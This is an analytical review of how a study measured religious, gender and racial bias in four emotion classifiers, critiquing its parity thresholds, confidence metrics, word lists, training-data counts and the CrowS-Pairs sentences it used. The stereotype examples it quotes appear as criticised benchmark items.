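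A gap of five sentences or fewer cannot reach significance on this test, since even a split of 5 to 0 gives p = 0.06. Ten of the 21 religion ratios below 0.8 come from gaps this small, including seven of the eight for joy.

An unbiased classifier can also easily fall below 0.8. Suppose it labels five sentences as joy in both the Christian and the Muslim version, and six more in only one version, with a coin toss deciding which. Its ratio stays at or above 0.8 only if the six split evenly. In the other 69% of cases, it would count as biased under the rule. A raw count of ratios below 0.8 therefore exaggerates the difference between religion and the other two categories, which had larger test sets.

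### The origin of the 0.8 rule

Kadan and colleagues take the threshold of 0.8 from a 2015 computer science paper by Michael Feldman and colleagues on "disparate impact", a concept in US discrimination law. US federal agencies had already adopted this threshold in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which cover hiring and promotion. Under this "four-fifths rule", the agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.7 and the difference needs an explanation.

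Under the guidelines, a ratio below the threshold may not amount to adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and the difference is not statistically significant. A ratio above the threshold can still count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. In the emotion study, the first provision would cast doubt on most of the joy ratios. The second would be relevant to fear, where ratios above 0.8 are often based on more sentences.

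The rule also assumes an outcome that people want, such as being hired, so it is clear which rate to compare. An emotion label is not clearly wanted or unwanted, and the ratio depends on whether one counts the label or its absence. BERT labelled 11 Christian and 5 Muslim sentences as joy, a ratio of 0.455, which fails the test. It gave some other label to 93 Christian and 99 Muslim sentences, so the same six-sentence difference produces a ratio of 0.94, which passes easily.

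### Muslim sentences received the most fear labels

In the recovered counts, all four models gave Muslim sentences more fear labels than Christian or Jewish ones. The difference between Muslim and Christian sentences was 9 labels in BERT, 9 in GPT-2, 8 in XLNet and 13 in T5. These differences barely show up in the parity ratio because fear was a common label, and only T5 has a Christian–Muslim ratio for fear below 0.8.

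These gaps are also more likely to pass the exact test than the gaps for joy. A lead of nine sentences is significant if no more than four pairs changed in the opposite direction, and XLNet's lead of eight is significant if no more than two did. For T5, as many as twelve pairs could have changed in the opposite direction. The actual numbers can't be determined without the individual predictions.

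XLNet and T5 did not give Muslim sentences higher fear scores than Christian ones, but they labelled more of the Muslim sentences as fear. The label counts therefore add to the evidence from the confidence scores, because a classifier can move several sentences from sadness to fear without becoming more confident about those it already labelled fear.

Sadness moved in the opposite direction, with all four models giving the label to fewer Muslim than Christian sentences, by margins of 5, 8, 14 and 9. The gaps in anger and joy between these two religions had no consistent direction, and neither did the gap in fear between Jewish and Christian sentences.

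Counting the changed labels also alters the ranking of the models. If a classifier's label totals differ between Christian and Muslim sentences, some sentences must have changed label, and the totals give the minimum number. That minimum is 11 of 104 for BERT, 13 for T5, 14 for GPT-2 and 15 for XLNet. XLNet therefore shows the largest shift between these two religions, although Kadan and colleagues rank it as the least biased model. Its ratios mostly stay above 0.8 because it spread its labels more evenly over anger, fear and sadness, so the changes affect larger counts and move the ratios less.

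All four models show the same pattern, but they are not independent tests. They were tested on the same 104 sentences, so a few sentences that sound more threatening with the word "Muslim" could produce the pattern in every model. They were also trained to label emotions on the same tweets, and any association between Muslims and fear in those tweets could affect all four. BERT and XLNet also share some of their pretraining text. A new set of sentences, or classifiers trained on different labelled data, would confirm the pattern more strongly than a fifth model tested in the same way.

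### Problems with the confidence scores

The confidence scores give 17 significant results for religion, but Kadan and colleagues applied the usual 0.05 threshold to every test. Their tables contain 176 p-values across all categories and test sets. Even if no real differences existed, about nine of these would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance.

The correction that Kiritchenko and Mohammad used lowers the significance threshold here to 0.05/176, or about 0.0003. On the crowd-written sentences, four of the 48 results for religion remain significant, along with six of the 16 for race and none for gender. All four religion results involve Muslim sentences. Three are for fear (two in GPT-2 and one in T5), and one is for anger (in BERT). The correction is strict, because many of the tests reuse the same sentences, and it favours race, which has more than five times as many pairs. Still,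 the evidence is again most reliable for fear.

The average difference for each emotion may also be based on fewer pairs than it seems. T5 labelled 8 Christian and 3 Jewish sentences as joy, so at least five pairs lost the label when the religion changed. Yet the average difference for joy is only 0.001. If the average included those five pairs, their scores would have to be almost identical before and after the change, which is unlikely.

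The value makes more sense if the average covers only pairs in which both sentences were labelled joy, and this comparison has at most three such pairs. The largest average difference in the study, T5's 0.183 for joy between Christian and Muslim sentences, would then come from at most five pairs. The measure would also leave out every pair whose label changed, though those pairs give the clearest evidence of a shift. GPT-2's result for fear is better supported, because up to 68 pairs could contribute to it.

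#### The average difference needs a baseline

Any change of wording can slightly alter a classifier's scores, so the average difference is above zero even for a classifier that favours no group. This was true of the 2018 systems that showed no significant gender lean. A value of 0.087 for religion therefore does not mean that religious bias moved the scores by 0.087.

Researchers could measure a baseline by swapping words that should not affect the emotion, such as "Methodist" and "Lutheran", in the same sentences. This would help separate the contrast between religions from general sensitivity to wording. If the neutral swaps also moved the scores by about 0.08, nearly all of the average difference for religion would reflect sensitivity to wording. If they moved the scores by only 0.02, most of the difference would come from the contrast between religions. Each category needs its own baseline,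 since swapping religious words may change the scores more or less than changing "he" to "she".

Kadan and colleagues did not run such a test, but the Christian–Jewish comparison gives a rough idea of the problem. Only two of its 16 score differences are significant, but the scores differ by 0.077 on average. The averages for the two comparisons with Muslim sentences are only 0.012 and 0.017 higher. This shows that most of the average difference in those comparisons can arise without a consistent bias toward one group, although 0.077 is not a true baseline because Christianity and Judaism are not a neutral contrast.

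#### The average confidence score favours the group listed first

The ACS is meant to show which group has the higher scores, but its formula is lopsided. Take two pairs that mirror each other. In one, group 1 scores 0.4 and group 2 scores 0.8, and in the other the scores are reversed. Neither group has an advantage, but the ACS is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(1-\frac{0.4}{0.8}\right)+\left(1-\frac{0.8}{0.4}\right)\right]=\frac{0.5-1}{2}=-0.25$$

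A negative value means that group 1 scores higher. If the researcher lists the groups in the opposite order, the result is still −0.25, but it now means that the other group scores higher. The winning label among four emotions always has a probability of at least 0.25, so a single pair can contribute anywhere from −3 to 0.75.

This can affect published results. T5's ACS for fear between Christian and Muslim sentences is −0.005, which suggests slightly higher scores for the Christian ones. The average difference is 0.079. If the two scores in every pair were 0.75 and 0.83, with each religion scoring higher in half of the pairs, the ACS would also be −0.005. The formula alone could therefore explain why T5 apparently scores Christian sentences higher.

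The tables list Christians first in 32 comparisons, and the ACS is negative in 22 of them. Large values such as T5's −0.320 for joy are unlikely to come only from the formula, but values close to zero are weak evidence of direction. The plain mean of the signed differences and the mean of the logarithms of the ratios both avoid the problem, and both are exactly zero in the example above.

### Measures for more than two groups

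Comparing three religions in pairs takes three tests, while comparing two racial groups takes one. If no bias existed and the tests were independent, the chance of finding at least one gap with p < 0.05 would be 14% with three tests and 5% with one. Four religions would take six tests, and ten would take 45.

Any two of the three ratios for an emotion determine the third, so the three are not separate pieces of evidence. For joy in BERT, the Christian–Muslim ratio is 0.455 and the Christian–Jewish ratio is 0.637. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.714, which matches the published Muslim–Jewish ratio of 0.713 apart from rounding. One unusual count can therefore produce two low ratios. T5 labelled only 9 Muslim sentences as sadness, compared with 18 Christian and 20 Jewish ones, and the low Muslim count appears in the table as two cases of bias.

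Czarnowska and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found 26 measures that compare a system's performance across groups. They showed that 22 of these belong to three families. In the formulas below, $\phi_i$ is the score for group $i$, for example the share of its sentences labelled fear, and $k$ is the number of groups. Each formula uses the absolute difference or range, though other comparisons are possible.

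A pairwise measure averages the gaps between all pairs of groups:

$$\frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}}\sum_{i<j}|\phi_i-\phi_j|$$

It shows how far apart two groups typically are. A background measure instead compares each group with a common reference score $\phi_b$:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}|\phi_b-\phi_i|$$

Researchers can compare a group's score with the score for all sentences together, for one privileged group, or for the original sentence before any identity term was changed. The last option comes closest to the neutral baseline described above. Researchers can also report each group's gap separately to show which groups are affected.

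Multi-group measures take all the scores at once. One example is the range:

$$\max_i \phi_i-\min_i \phi_i$$

The standard deviation of the scores is another measure. Both indicate whether the category affects the output, but not which groups are responsible.

The next table shows the results of the three approaches for BERT's joy and fear labels. Values are sentence counts out of 104, and the background is the mean count for the three religions.

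| Emotion | Christian, Muslim, Jewish | Pairwise | Background | Range | Lowest parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 11, 5, 7 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 6 | 0.455 |
| Fear | 54, 63, 61 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 9 | 0.857 |

All three absolute measures show a larger gap for fear, while the parity ratio shows a larger gap for joy. The same reversal appears across the four models. The mean range is 11 sentences for fear, 9.5 for sadness, about 6 for anger and about 4 for joy, but joy has eight parity ratios below 0.8 and fear has only two. The conclusion that religion mainly affects joy and sadness therefore depends on using ratios.

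Absolute gaps also don't show how large a change is relative to the original count. A change of five sentences matters more if the classifier found joy in only eight sentences than if it found joy in eighty. Czarnowska and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the results for each group. They also suggest using at least one measure based on labels and one based on probabilities, with a significance test if necessary.

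Some widely used measures of bias grow with the number of groups. Two influential ones add up the gaps between each group and the background without dividing by the number of groups. Another adds up the gaps between pairs of groups but divides by the number of groups instead of the number of pairs. This makes no difference with three groups, which form three pairs, but ten groups form 45 pairs, so the result is 4.5 times too large. Such measures would make religion look worse than gender just because a test set covers more religions than genders.

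A regression model offers another way to avoid separate tests for each pair. Câmara and colleagues used one to study gender and ethnicity together. Their model predicts the emotion score $Y$ from two variables, each of which is 1 if the sentence mentions a particular group and 0 otherwise:

$$Y=\beta_0+\beta_1X_1+\beta_2X_2+\beta_3X_1X_2$$

If $X_1$ stands for women and $X_2$ for Arab names, $\beta_3$ measures any difference in Arab women's scores that the two separate effects do not explain. The model is a beta regression, a method for values between 0 and 1. For religion, one variable could mark Muslim sentences and another Jewish ones, with Christian sentences as the reference. The combined term would then be unnecessary. But the equation has no term for the wording of each sentence, so it would lose the main advantage of matched pairs unless researchers added one.

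Czarnowska and colleagues also compared religion, gender and race directly, using sentiment instead of emotion. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, on SemEval-2018 tweets. One version classified text as positive or negative, and another added a neutral class. The test covered ten religions including atheism, eight gender groups and six racial groups. Each category had 60 templates, split equally between positive, neutral and negative, so religion did not have the disadvantage of a smaller test set. Half of the templates were general sentences of the same kind for every category, and the other half were specific to one category.

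The Friedman test, run on each category, ranks all groups within each template and checks whether some groups consistently rank higher. The p-values were far below 0.05 for all three categories. For the two-label classifier, they were about 10⁻²³ for religion, 10⁻⁸ for gender and 10⁻⁵ for race. These values do not measure the size of the bias, and they depend on the number of groups.

Kendall's W, which can be calculated from the same results, allows a better comparison. It ranges from 0, when there is no agreement in how the groups rank across templates, to 1, when the groups rank in the same order on every template.

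| Classifier | Religion | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Positive, neutral or negative | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Religion has the highest W for both classifiers, which supports the finding by Kadan and colleagues with a different task, model and test set. However, its lead over gender is small for the three-label classifier, and W measures how consistent the ranking is rather than how far apart the scores are.

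The result for gender also depends heavily on which groups the test includes. The eight gender groups covered terms such as "cis", "trans" and "agender". When Czarnowska and colleagues compared only typical male and female names, the two-label classifier showed no significant difference (p = 0.87), but the three-label classifier did (p = 0.000003). A study that represents gender by "he" and "she" and religion by "Christian", "Muslim" and "Jewish" may therefore find a wider gap for religion than for gender partly because its set of genders is narrow.

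## Emotion words near religious words in training text

Before testing the classifiers, Kadan and colleagues checked the four language models' training text for bias. They counted how often words for anger, fear, joy and sadness appeared in the same sentence as words for a religion, gender or race. Joy words made up a larger share of the matches for Christian terms than for Muslim or Jewish terms. But this result depends heavily on the word lists, because the Christian list includes "Christmas" and "Santa", while the Muslim list includes "ISIS" and "Taliban".

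### How the count works

The method uses one list of words for each emotion and one for each group. For each sentence that contains at least one joy word and at least one Christian word, a program adds one to the Christian–joy count. A second joy word in the same sentence adds nothing, but a fear word would also add one to the Christian–fear count. The program ignores grammar, so "The imam felt no fear" adds one to the Muslim–fear count.

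The researchers then converted the counts into percentages for each group. If $n(e,g)$ is the number of sentences with a word for emotion $e$ and a word for group $g$, the share is

$$\text{share}(e,g)=100\times\frac{n(e,g)}{\sum_{e'} n(e',g)}$$

where the sum covers all four emotions. A fear share of 36% for Muslim terms therefore does not mean that 36% of sentences about Muslims contain a fear word. It means that fear accounts for 36% of the matches between Muslim terms and any of the four emotions. Sentences without an emotion word drop out. The shares also add up to 100%, so extra joy matches for a group automatically lower its share of fear.

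The printed algorithm has an error: it sets a flag when it finds an emotion word but never clears the flag before the next sentence. After the first joy word, every later sentence with a Christian word would count as joy, and in a large text all four shares would end up near 25%. The published shares differ widely, so the program the researchers ran probably worked as they describe.

The researchers used two complete collections and two samples. The complete collections were Wikipedia, with 96 million sentences, and BookCorpus, a collection of books from the web, with 91 million. The Wikipedia text dates from June 2022, years after BERT's release. The samples were 250,000 documents that OpenAI had released from WebText, GPT-2's training collection, and a small part of C4, T5's web training collection. The C4 sample has 731 megabytes of text, compared with 305 gigabytes in the main part. The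 researchers left out three of XLNet's five sources.

### Religion gaps are much wider than racial gaps

The table gives the published percentages, rounded to one decimal place. The "All text" column shows each emotion's share of all emotion-word matches, whether or not the sentence mentions a group. It is calculated from the totals that Kadan and colleagues report for each collection.

| Text and emotion | All text | Christian | Muslim | Jewish | European American | African American |
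|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia anger | 9.6 | 8.6 | 11.7 | 13.9 | 10.4 | 10.7 |
| Wikipedia fear | 13.4 | 9.8 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 14.7 | 14.6 |
| Wikipedia joy | 44.6 | 51.9 | 36.5 | 41.9 | 45.5 | 45.3 |
| Wikipedia sadness | 32.4 | 29.7 | 34.8 | 28.1 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| BookCorpus anger | 14.5 | 12.2 | 13.7 | 18.6 | 15.1 | 17.1 |
| BookCorpus fear | 22.7 | 14.7 | 21.4 | 16.4 | 23.1 | 23.5 |
| BookCorpus joy | 43.4 | 51.1 | 44.5 | 40.8 | 44.0 | 41.1 |
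| BookCorpus sadness | 19.3 | 22.0 | 20.3 | 24.1 | 18.1 | 18.6 |
| WebText anger | 11.3 | 12.9 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 15.1 | 16.5 |
| WebText fear | 19.2 | 16.7 | 36.0 | 28.4 | 21.1 | 21.0 |
| WebText joy | 49.6 | 47.5 | 25.1 | 27.5 | 43.7 | 42.4 |
| WebText sadness | 20.0 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 24.5 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| C4 anger | 5.9 | 6.2 | 11.2 | 13.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| C4 fear | 11.8 | 9.3 | 23.1 | 19.7 | 13.6 | 13.5 |
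| C4 joy | 70.0 | 68.1 | 44.3 | 45.8 | 63.5 | 64.0 |
| C4 sadness | 12.4 | 16.4 | 21.4 | 21.1 | 15.9 | 14.9 |

Joy makes up 48% to 68% of the matches for Christian terms, 25% to 45% for Muslim terms and 28% to 46% for Jewish terms. Fear makes up 9% to 17% for Christian terms, 17% to 36% for Muslim terms and 16% to 28% for Jewish terms. The share of anger matches is highest for Jewish terms in all four collections.

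The two racial groups differ by less than one percentage point in 11 of the 16 rows. Their largest gap is 2.9 points, for joy in BookCorpus. The largest gap between men and women is 4.2 points, for joy in WebText. By contrast, the gap in joy between Christian and Muslim terms ranges from 6.6 points in BookCorpus to 23.8 in C4.

Compared with all text, the religion gap has different origins in different collections. In the two web samples, the Christian shares of joy and fear are close to those for text in general, while Muslim and Jewish terms have much less joy and more fear. In BookCorpus, the Muslim shares are close to the general ones, and Christian terms have unusually little fear. Hostility toward Muslims therefore does not seem to run through all of this text. The web samples probably contain more news about war and terrorism, which could explain the difference from the books.

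### Christmas in one list, ISIS in another

Kadan and colleagues searched for 99 Christian, 122 Muslim and 111 Jewish terms, and their preprint lists them all. Each list starts from obvious words, such as "church", "mosque" and "synagogue", and adds many less obvious ones.

The Christian list includes "Christmas", "xmas", "carols", "Santa" and "Easter", along with "grace", "saints", "Carolina" and the first names Mary, Jim, Thomas and Christina. It also includes the abbreviation "st", so any street or town with "St" in its name could count as Christian.

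The Muslim list has "ISIS", "Taliban", "Qaeda", "jihadists", "Osama" and "Laden". Its place names include Afghanistan, Pakistan, Iran, Kuwait, Kabul and Karachi. It also has common Muslim names, along with "al" and "bin", which also occur in "et al." and "rubbish bin". The Christian list contains no armed groups and no words for religious violence, such as "crusade".

The Jewish list includes "Hanukkah" and "Passover", but also "Auschwitz", "Holocaust", "Israel" and the names of four Israeli political parties (Likud, Kadima, Meretz and Shas). Much of the text containing these words is about genocide, war or elections.

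The emotion lists add to the problem. "Terror", "horrors" and "threat" count as fear, "hostilities" as anger, and "defeat" and "suffered" as sadness. "Great" is on the joy list, so a sentence about Great Britain can count as joyful, and "terrific" is on the fear list. Sadness has a much larger share in Wikipedia than in BookCorpus, perhaps because encyclopedia articles often report who "defeated" whom in battles, elections and matches.

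With these lists, "Jim was happy with the hotel" counts as a match between Christians and joy, "The threat from ISIS has grown" as a match between Muslims and fear, and "Survivors described the horrors of Auschwitz" as a match between Jews and fear. None of these sentences expresses an attitude toward ordinary Christians, Muslims or Jews. Enough sentences like them could produce the whole pattern in the table, even if the text never described ordinary believers.

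An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that writers treat ordinary Christians and Muslims identically, so that the matches for both are 45% joy and 15% fear. Suppose also that 30% of all Christian matches come from holiday sentences, where 80% are joy and 5% are fear, and that 50% of all Muslim matches come from reports on armed groups, where 10% are joy and 50% are fear. The totals are then 55.5% joy and 12% fear for Christians, and 27.5% joy and 32.5% fear for Muslims. This resembles the WebText result, even though writers treat ordinary believers of both religions the same way.

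One argument for wide lists is that a language model learns from reports on ISIS as well as from sentences about Muslim neighbours, and may carry an association from one to the other. Counting such reports makes sense for studying this transfer, but the count cannot then serve as evidence of Islamophobia in the text, because a factual report on a terrorist attack and an insult to Muslims add the same amount to it.

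Separate counts for each word would help show what causes the gap. If it persisted when only "Christian", "Muslim", "Jewish" and their plurals were counted, words for holidays and armed groups could not be its main cause. Kadan and colleagues publish only percentages for whole lists, so readers cannot tell how much "Christmas" or "Iran" contributed.

### The lists came partly from a search for biased words

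Kadan and colleagues compiled their lists from six earlier works and added grammatical variants. They do not give a source for each word, but many of the stranger entries match words in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, in which Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce bias in text generated by GPT-2. Both works connect Christianity with "brees" and "varvatos", the surnames of an American football player and a fashion designer. Both connect Judaism with "vesicle" and "wanaque", a town in New Jersey. Two research groups are very unlikely to have chosen these words independently.

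Liang and colleagues found the words automatically. They used word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words so that words from similar contexts have similar numbers. They started with sets of corresponding words, such as "synagogue, church, mosque" and "rabbi, priest, imam". Subtracting each set's average vector left the differences between the religions. A statistical method called principal component analysis then found the main directions $b_1,\dots,b_k$ of these differences, and the researchers scored each word vector $w$ by how far it extends along them:

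$$\text{score}(w)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} b_j^{\top}w$$

The list for each religion contained the 100 words with the highest scores. Liang and colleagues wanted to find words "at risk of capturing undesirable associations" so that their method could make GPT-2 less likely to produce them in the wrong context. They did not intend the words as neutral names for religious groups. Five people checked the list for Islam and judged that 32% of the words showed severely negative bias.

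Kadan and colleagues used such words to represent Muslims, which makes their measurement partly circular. The vectors linked "Taliban" and "jihadists" to Islam because of how people write about Islam, so counting fear words around those terms partly measures the association that put them on the list.

Kadan and colleagues did not copy all of Liang and colleagues' words. Their Muslim list omits "terror", "terrorism" and "terrorist", which are among Liang and colleagues' top words for Islam, and their Jewish list likewise omits "Nazi" and "Hitler". "Santa" appears in both works, but "Christmas" and "carols" are not in Liang and colleagues' tables, so they must come from another source.

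### Odd words matter less for gender and race

The gender lists contain odd words too. The male list includes "Ratzinger", "beard" and "murderer", and the female list includes "lingerie", "witch" and "temptress". "Groom" and "nephew" are on both. However, the lists also include "he", "his", "she" and "her", which are so common that a few odd words can hardly change the total.

Religion has no words as common as the gendered ones. Liang and colleagues searched 948,573 sentences from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit and other sources, and found 15,162 usable examples for gender and 1,176 for religion, nearly half of which contained "church". If "Muslim" and "Jewish" are rare in the text, a few frequent entries in a list of religious words, such as "Iran" and "Israel", can dominate the count.

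The list for non-binary people suggests that loaded words can skew results when a list has no common neutral ones. It includes "castrated" and "unmanly" but not "non-binary". In Wikipedia, its fear share is 21.0%, compared with 12.6% for men, a wider gap than any between men and women.

The race lists consist mainly of first names, which gives the two groups comparable entries without an obvious emotional slant. But the European American list also includes "American", "European" and "euro", and the African American list includes "black", "diamond", "precious" and "Asia". Sentences about American companies, black dresses and diamond rings could hide a real difference in how writers describe Black and white people, so the counts may understate the racial gap as well as overstate the religious one.

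### The fine-tuning tweets rarely mention religion

Kadan and colleagues also counted words in the fine-tuning tweets. Mohammad, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues (2018) explain in *SemEval-2018 Task 1* that the organisers searched Twitter for emotion words, not for topics or groups. For each emotion they chose 50 to 100 search terms, such as "angry" and "fury" for anger, so religion entered the data only by chance. The *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* reports that the first collection covered only three weeks from 22 November 2016, with at most 50 tweets per search term. Mohammad and colleagues gathered more tweets in June and July 2017.

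The percentages show how rarely this happened. For Jewish terms they are 0% anger, 75% fear, 25% joy and 0% sadness, which could come from as few as four matches, three for fear and one for joy. Three tweets would be enough to produce these matches if one tweet contained both emotions. The smallest numbers that fit the other rows are below. Two published values differ slightly from these fractions, and their rows add up to just over 100%.

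| Group | Anger | Fear | Joy | Sadness | Total matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 3 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| Muslim | 11 | 46 | 9 | 8 | 74 |
| Jewish | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| European American | 23 | 32 | 35 | 12 | 102 |
| African American | 24 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 46 |

Even these numbers may be too high. Mohammad and colleagues report 7,100 tweets in the 2016 collection. Kadan and colleagues used 8,566 tweets for training and 1,464 for validation, or 10,030 in all. The 2016 collection and the validation set add up to 8,564, almost exactly the size of the training set, so the training set may include the validation tweets. If so, the total of 10,030 counts them twice.

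In the Muslim row, fear accounts for 62% of matches, compared with 28% in the tweets as a whole. If "terror" was among the search terms for fear, the search would have brought in tweets about attacks. The percentages are based on word matches rather than emotion labels, but the two often coincide because the organisers used emotion words to find the tweets.

### Do the classifiers follow the counts?

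Kadan and colleagues suggest that imbalances in text "may eventually trigger chances of bias in learning models". If they are right, each classifier's gaps should at least resemble those in the text it learned from.

The classifiers' labels match the emotion words in the training text for fear and Muslims, since all four classifiers gave the fear label most often to Muslim sentences, but the match is otherwise poor. Joy is much more common near Christian than near Muslim terms in the WebText sample, yet GPT-2 labelled more Muslim than Christian sentences as joy. In the two web samples, the fear share for Jewish terms is 10 to 12 points above the Christian one, but GPT-2 and T5 gave slightly fewer fear labels to Jewish sentences than to Christian ones. BERT produced the only low parity ratios for race, although the racial gaps in its two text collections are below 3 points.

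The tweets match the results better in some respects. All four classifiers learned from the tweets, which link Muslim terms with fear. The tweets also link African American terms with anger and European American terms with joy and fear. Most of the racial gaps in the classifiers' scores follow the same pattern, including the unexpectedly higher fear scores for names common among European Americans.

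That match is weak evidence because it relies on a few dozen tweets and was not predicted in advance. The simple baseline that Kiritchenko and Mohammad trained on the individual words of these tweets also showed almost no difference between racial groups of names. Unlike a word-counting baseline, a pretrained model might extend what it learns about "black" to names it associates with Black people. Both sources could therefore matter, with the tweets linking "black" to an emotion and pretraining linking it to the names.

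### Experiments on how bias passes through training

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) directly tested what they call the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that a pretrained model's stereotypes carry over to the finished classifier. They used RoBERTa for two tasks, predicting occupations from biographies and recognising toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. The toxicity test covered 50 identity terms for gender, race, ethnicity, sexuality and religion.

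Steed and colleagues changed the model before fine-tuning and checked whether the classifier's bias changed too. In one condition they replaced all pretrained weights with random ones, and in others they added random noise or removed bias from the word vectors. The classifier's bias stayed largely the same. In the toxicity classifier, adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the typical bias but not the largest biases. Without pretraining, that classifier was also much less accurate, at 67% compared with 94%.

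They then used a regression to compare the influence of the two stages:

$$\log B=\beta_0+\beta_1U+\beta_2D+\text{controls}$$

For toxicity, $B$ measures how readily the classifier wrongly flags harmless comments that contain a given identity term. $U$ is the negative sentiment the pretrained model associates with the term, and $D$ is the proportion of fine-tuning comments containing the term that are toxic. A one-standard-deviation increase in $U$ was associated with a 3.7% rise in false alarms, and a 10% increase in $D$ with a 6.3% rise. The fine-tuning data thus explained more of the bias.

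Yet when the researchers removed some of the comments in those data that mention identity groups, the pretrained classifier's bias hardly changed. Similar changes had an effect only in models without pretraining. Steed and colleagues point out that such removals alter how often words occur together but not the sentences in which the remaining words appear. The counts of Kadan and colleagues call for the same caution, because a count can predict a classifier's bias even when adjusting the count would not remove that bias.

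These results do not settle the question for religion and emotion. The toxicity data contained enough comments about identity groups for the classifier to learn from, but very few of the emotion tweets are about Christians or Jews. Pretraining could have more influence when the fine-tuning data contains so little information about these groups.

Other studies show that earlier stages of training can affect bias in a later task. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin and colleagues (2020) first fine-tuned a model with a penalty for bias, then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it for another task without the penalty. According to Steed and colleagues' summary, the first step can reduce bias in the later task. The method of adaptation may also affect how much bias transfers. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted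 Language Models* covers only gender, but it contrasts the weak transfer found under fine-tuning with clear transfer when users adapt a model through written instructions.

Research tracing associations between religions and emotions to training text has advanced less than research on model outputs. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues counted the words the model produced near the names of religions and races, and called for better analysis of how sentiment relates to groups and input data. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (2025) includes religion and asks newer models how intensely a person feels an emotion, but it also measures the models' answers. In law, Munir (2026) argues in *Islamophobic Artificial Intelligence in the U.S* that biased datasets can reproduce Islamophobia, and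 calls for audits and human oversight. None of these three works traces an association between a religion and an emotion from particular training texts to a model's output.

### What a causal test would need

To test this directly, researchers could train the same language model on two versions of a text that differ only in how religions and emotions occur together. They could make the second version by swapping "Muslim" and "Christian" in a random half of the sentences where the swap makes sense. Unlike deletion, swapping would keep the amount of text and the emotion words the same. They would then fine-tune both models on the same tweets and compare their fear labels on new matched pairs. If the text causes the gap in fear labels, the gap should be smaller in the model trained on the swapped version, and should shrink less if only a quarter of the sentences are swapped.

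To test the effect of the tweets separately, researchers could remove the few that mention religion, or swap the religious words in them, while leaving the pretrained model unchanged. Testing all four combinations of original or edited pretraining text with original or edited tweets would show the effect of each source and whether the two reinforce each other. Each combination needs several training runs with different random starting points.

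A first step that needs less compute would be to repeat the fine-tuning without the tweets that mention Muslims, since this requires no new pretraining. If the extra fear labels for Muslim sentences disappeared, a few dozen tweets would explain a result that the researchers attributed to Islamophobia in millions of sentences.

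## When swapping a religious word changes what the sentence means

A matched pair reveals bias only if the right answer is the same for both sentences. This usually holds for gender, because "she" can replace "he" in most English sentences without changing the emotion they express. Religious words are harder to swap. "Christian" can be a man's first name, "Jewish" describes a people as well as a faith, and a remark about Ramadan or the Pope fits only one religion. Part of the measured gap between religions may therefore come from pairs whose two sentences don't mean the same thing.

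### How crowdworkers wrote the religion sentences

The religion sentences in the four-model experiment come from *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020). The researchers paid people in the United States, through the online task market Amazon Mechanical Turk, to write a sentence that expressed or contradicted a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, then copy it with an advantaged group substituted. Five other workers checked each pair, which stayed in the collection if at least three of the six people, counting the writer, accepted it. Of 2,000 pairs, 1,508 passed. Only 105 of those concern religion, compared with 262 for gender and 516 for race.

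Nangia and colleagues designed the pairs for language models, not for emotion classifiers. Their score measures how easily a model predicts the words that the two sentences share. A program hides one shared word at a time and adds up the log probabilities the model gives to the hidden words:

$$\text{score}(S)=\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid U_{\setminus u_i}, M)$$

$U$ stands for the shared words and $M$ for the words that identify the group. The group words are always visible, so a sentence about John doesn't score higher just because "John" is a common name. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence gets the higher score. A model without a preference would score 50%.

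| Category | Pairs | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 105 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 75.2 |
| Gender | 262 | 58.0 | 57.3 | 64.9 |
| Race | 516 | 58.1 | 62.0 | 64.3 |
| Disability | 60 | 61.7 | 71.7 | 81.7 |
| All nine categories | 1,508 | 60.5 | 64.1 | 67.0 |

All three models scored worse on religion than on gender or race, well before Kadan and colleagues reported a similar ranking for emotions. The two results are not independent, because both studies used nearly the same religion sentences. If the crowdworkers wrote blunter stereotypes about Jews and Muslims than about women, both results would reflect that. The religion scores are also only 9 to 14 points higher than the gender and race scores, and with 105 pairs, they have a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

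In one religion pair, one version begins "The crafty Jews made a plan to steal the money" and goes on to call them greedy. The other replaces "Jews" with "Christians". Each original pair covers only two groups, so Kadan and colleagues must have added at least one version of each sentence to compare three religions. A slander about Jews and money would then also appear in their test as a sentence about Muslims.

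### What an audit found

In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) audited four stereotype test sets, including CrowS-Pairs. They checked what each pair was supposed to measure and whether its wording could measure it. Four of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 100 pairs from CrowS-Pairs. Only 3% had none of the flaws on their list, and another 4% had only basic ones, such as spelling mistakes or several changes at once. An editor then counted the individual flaws in the same sample. The table shows nine of these flaws, with examples from the audit.

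| Flaw | Pairs out of about 100 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The two sentences do not contrast a stereotype with a weaker one | 33 | "Asian / Indian fathers are the dictators in their families" |
| Unnatural wording | 30 | "little black / white Drew" |
| Several things change at once | 16 | "He is Asian and nerdy" / "She is white and outgoing" |
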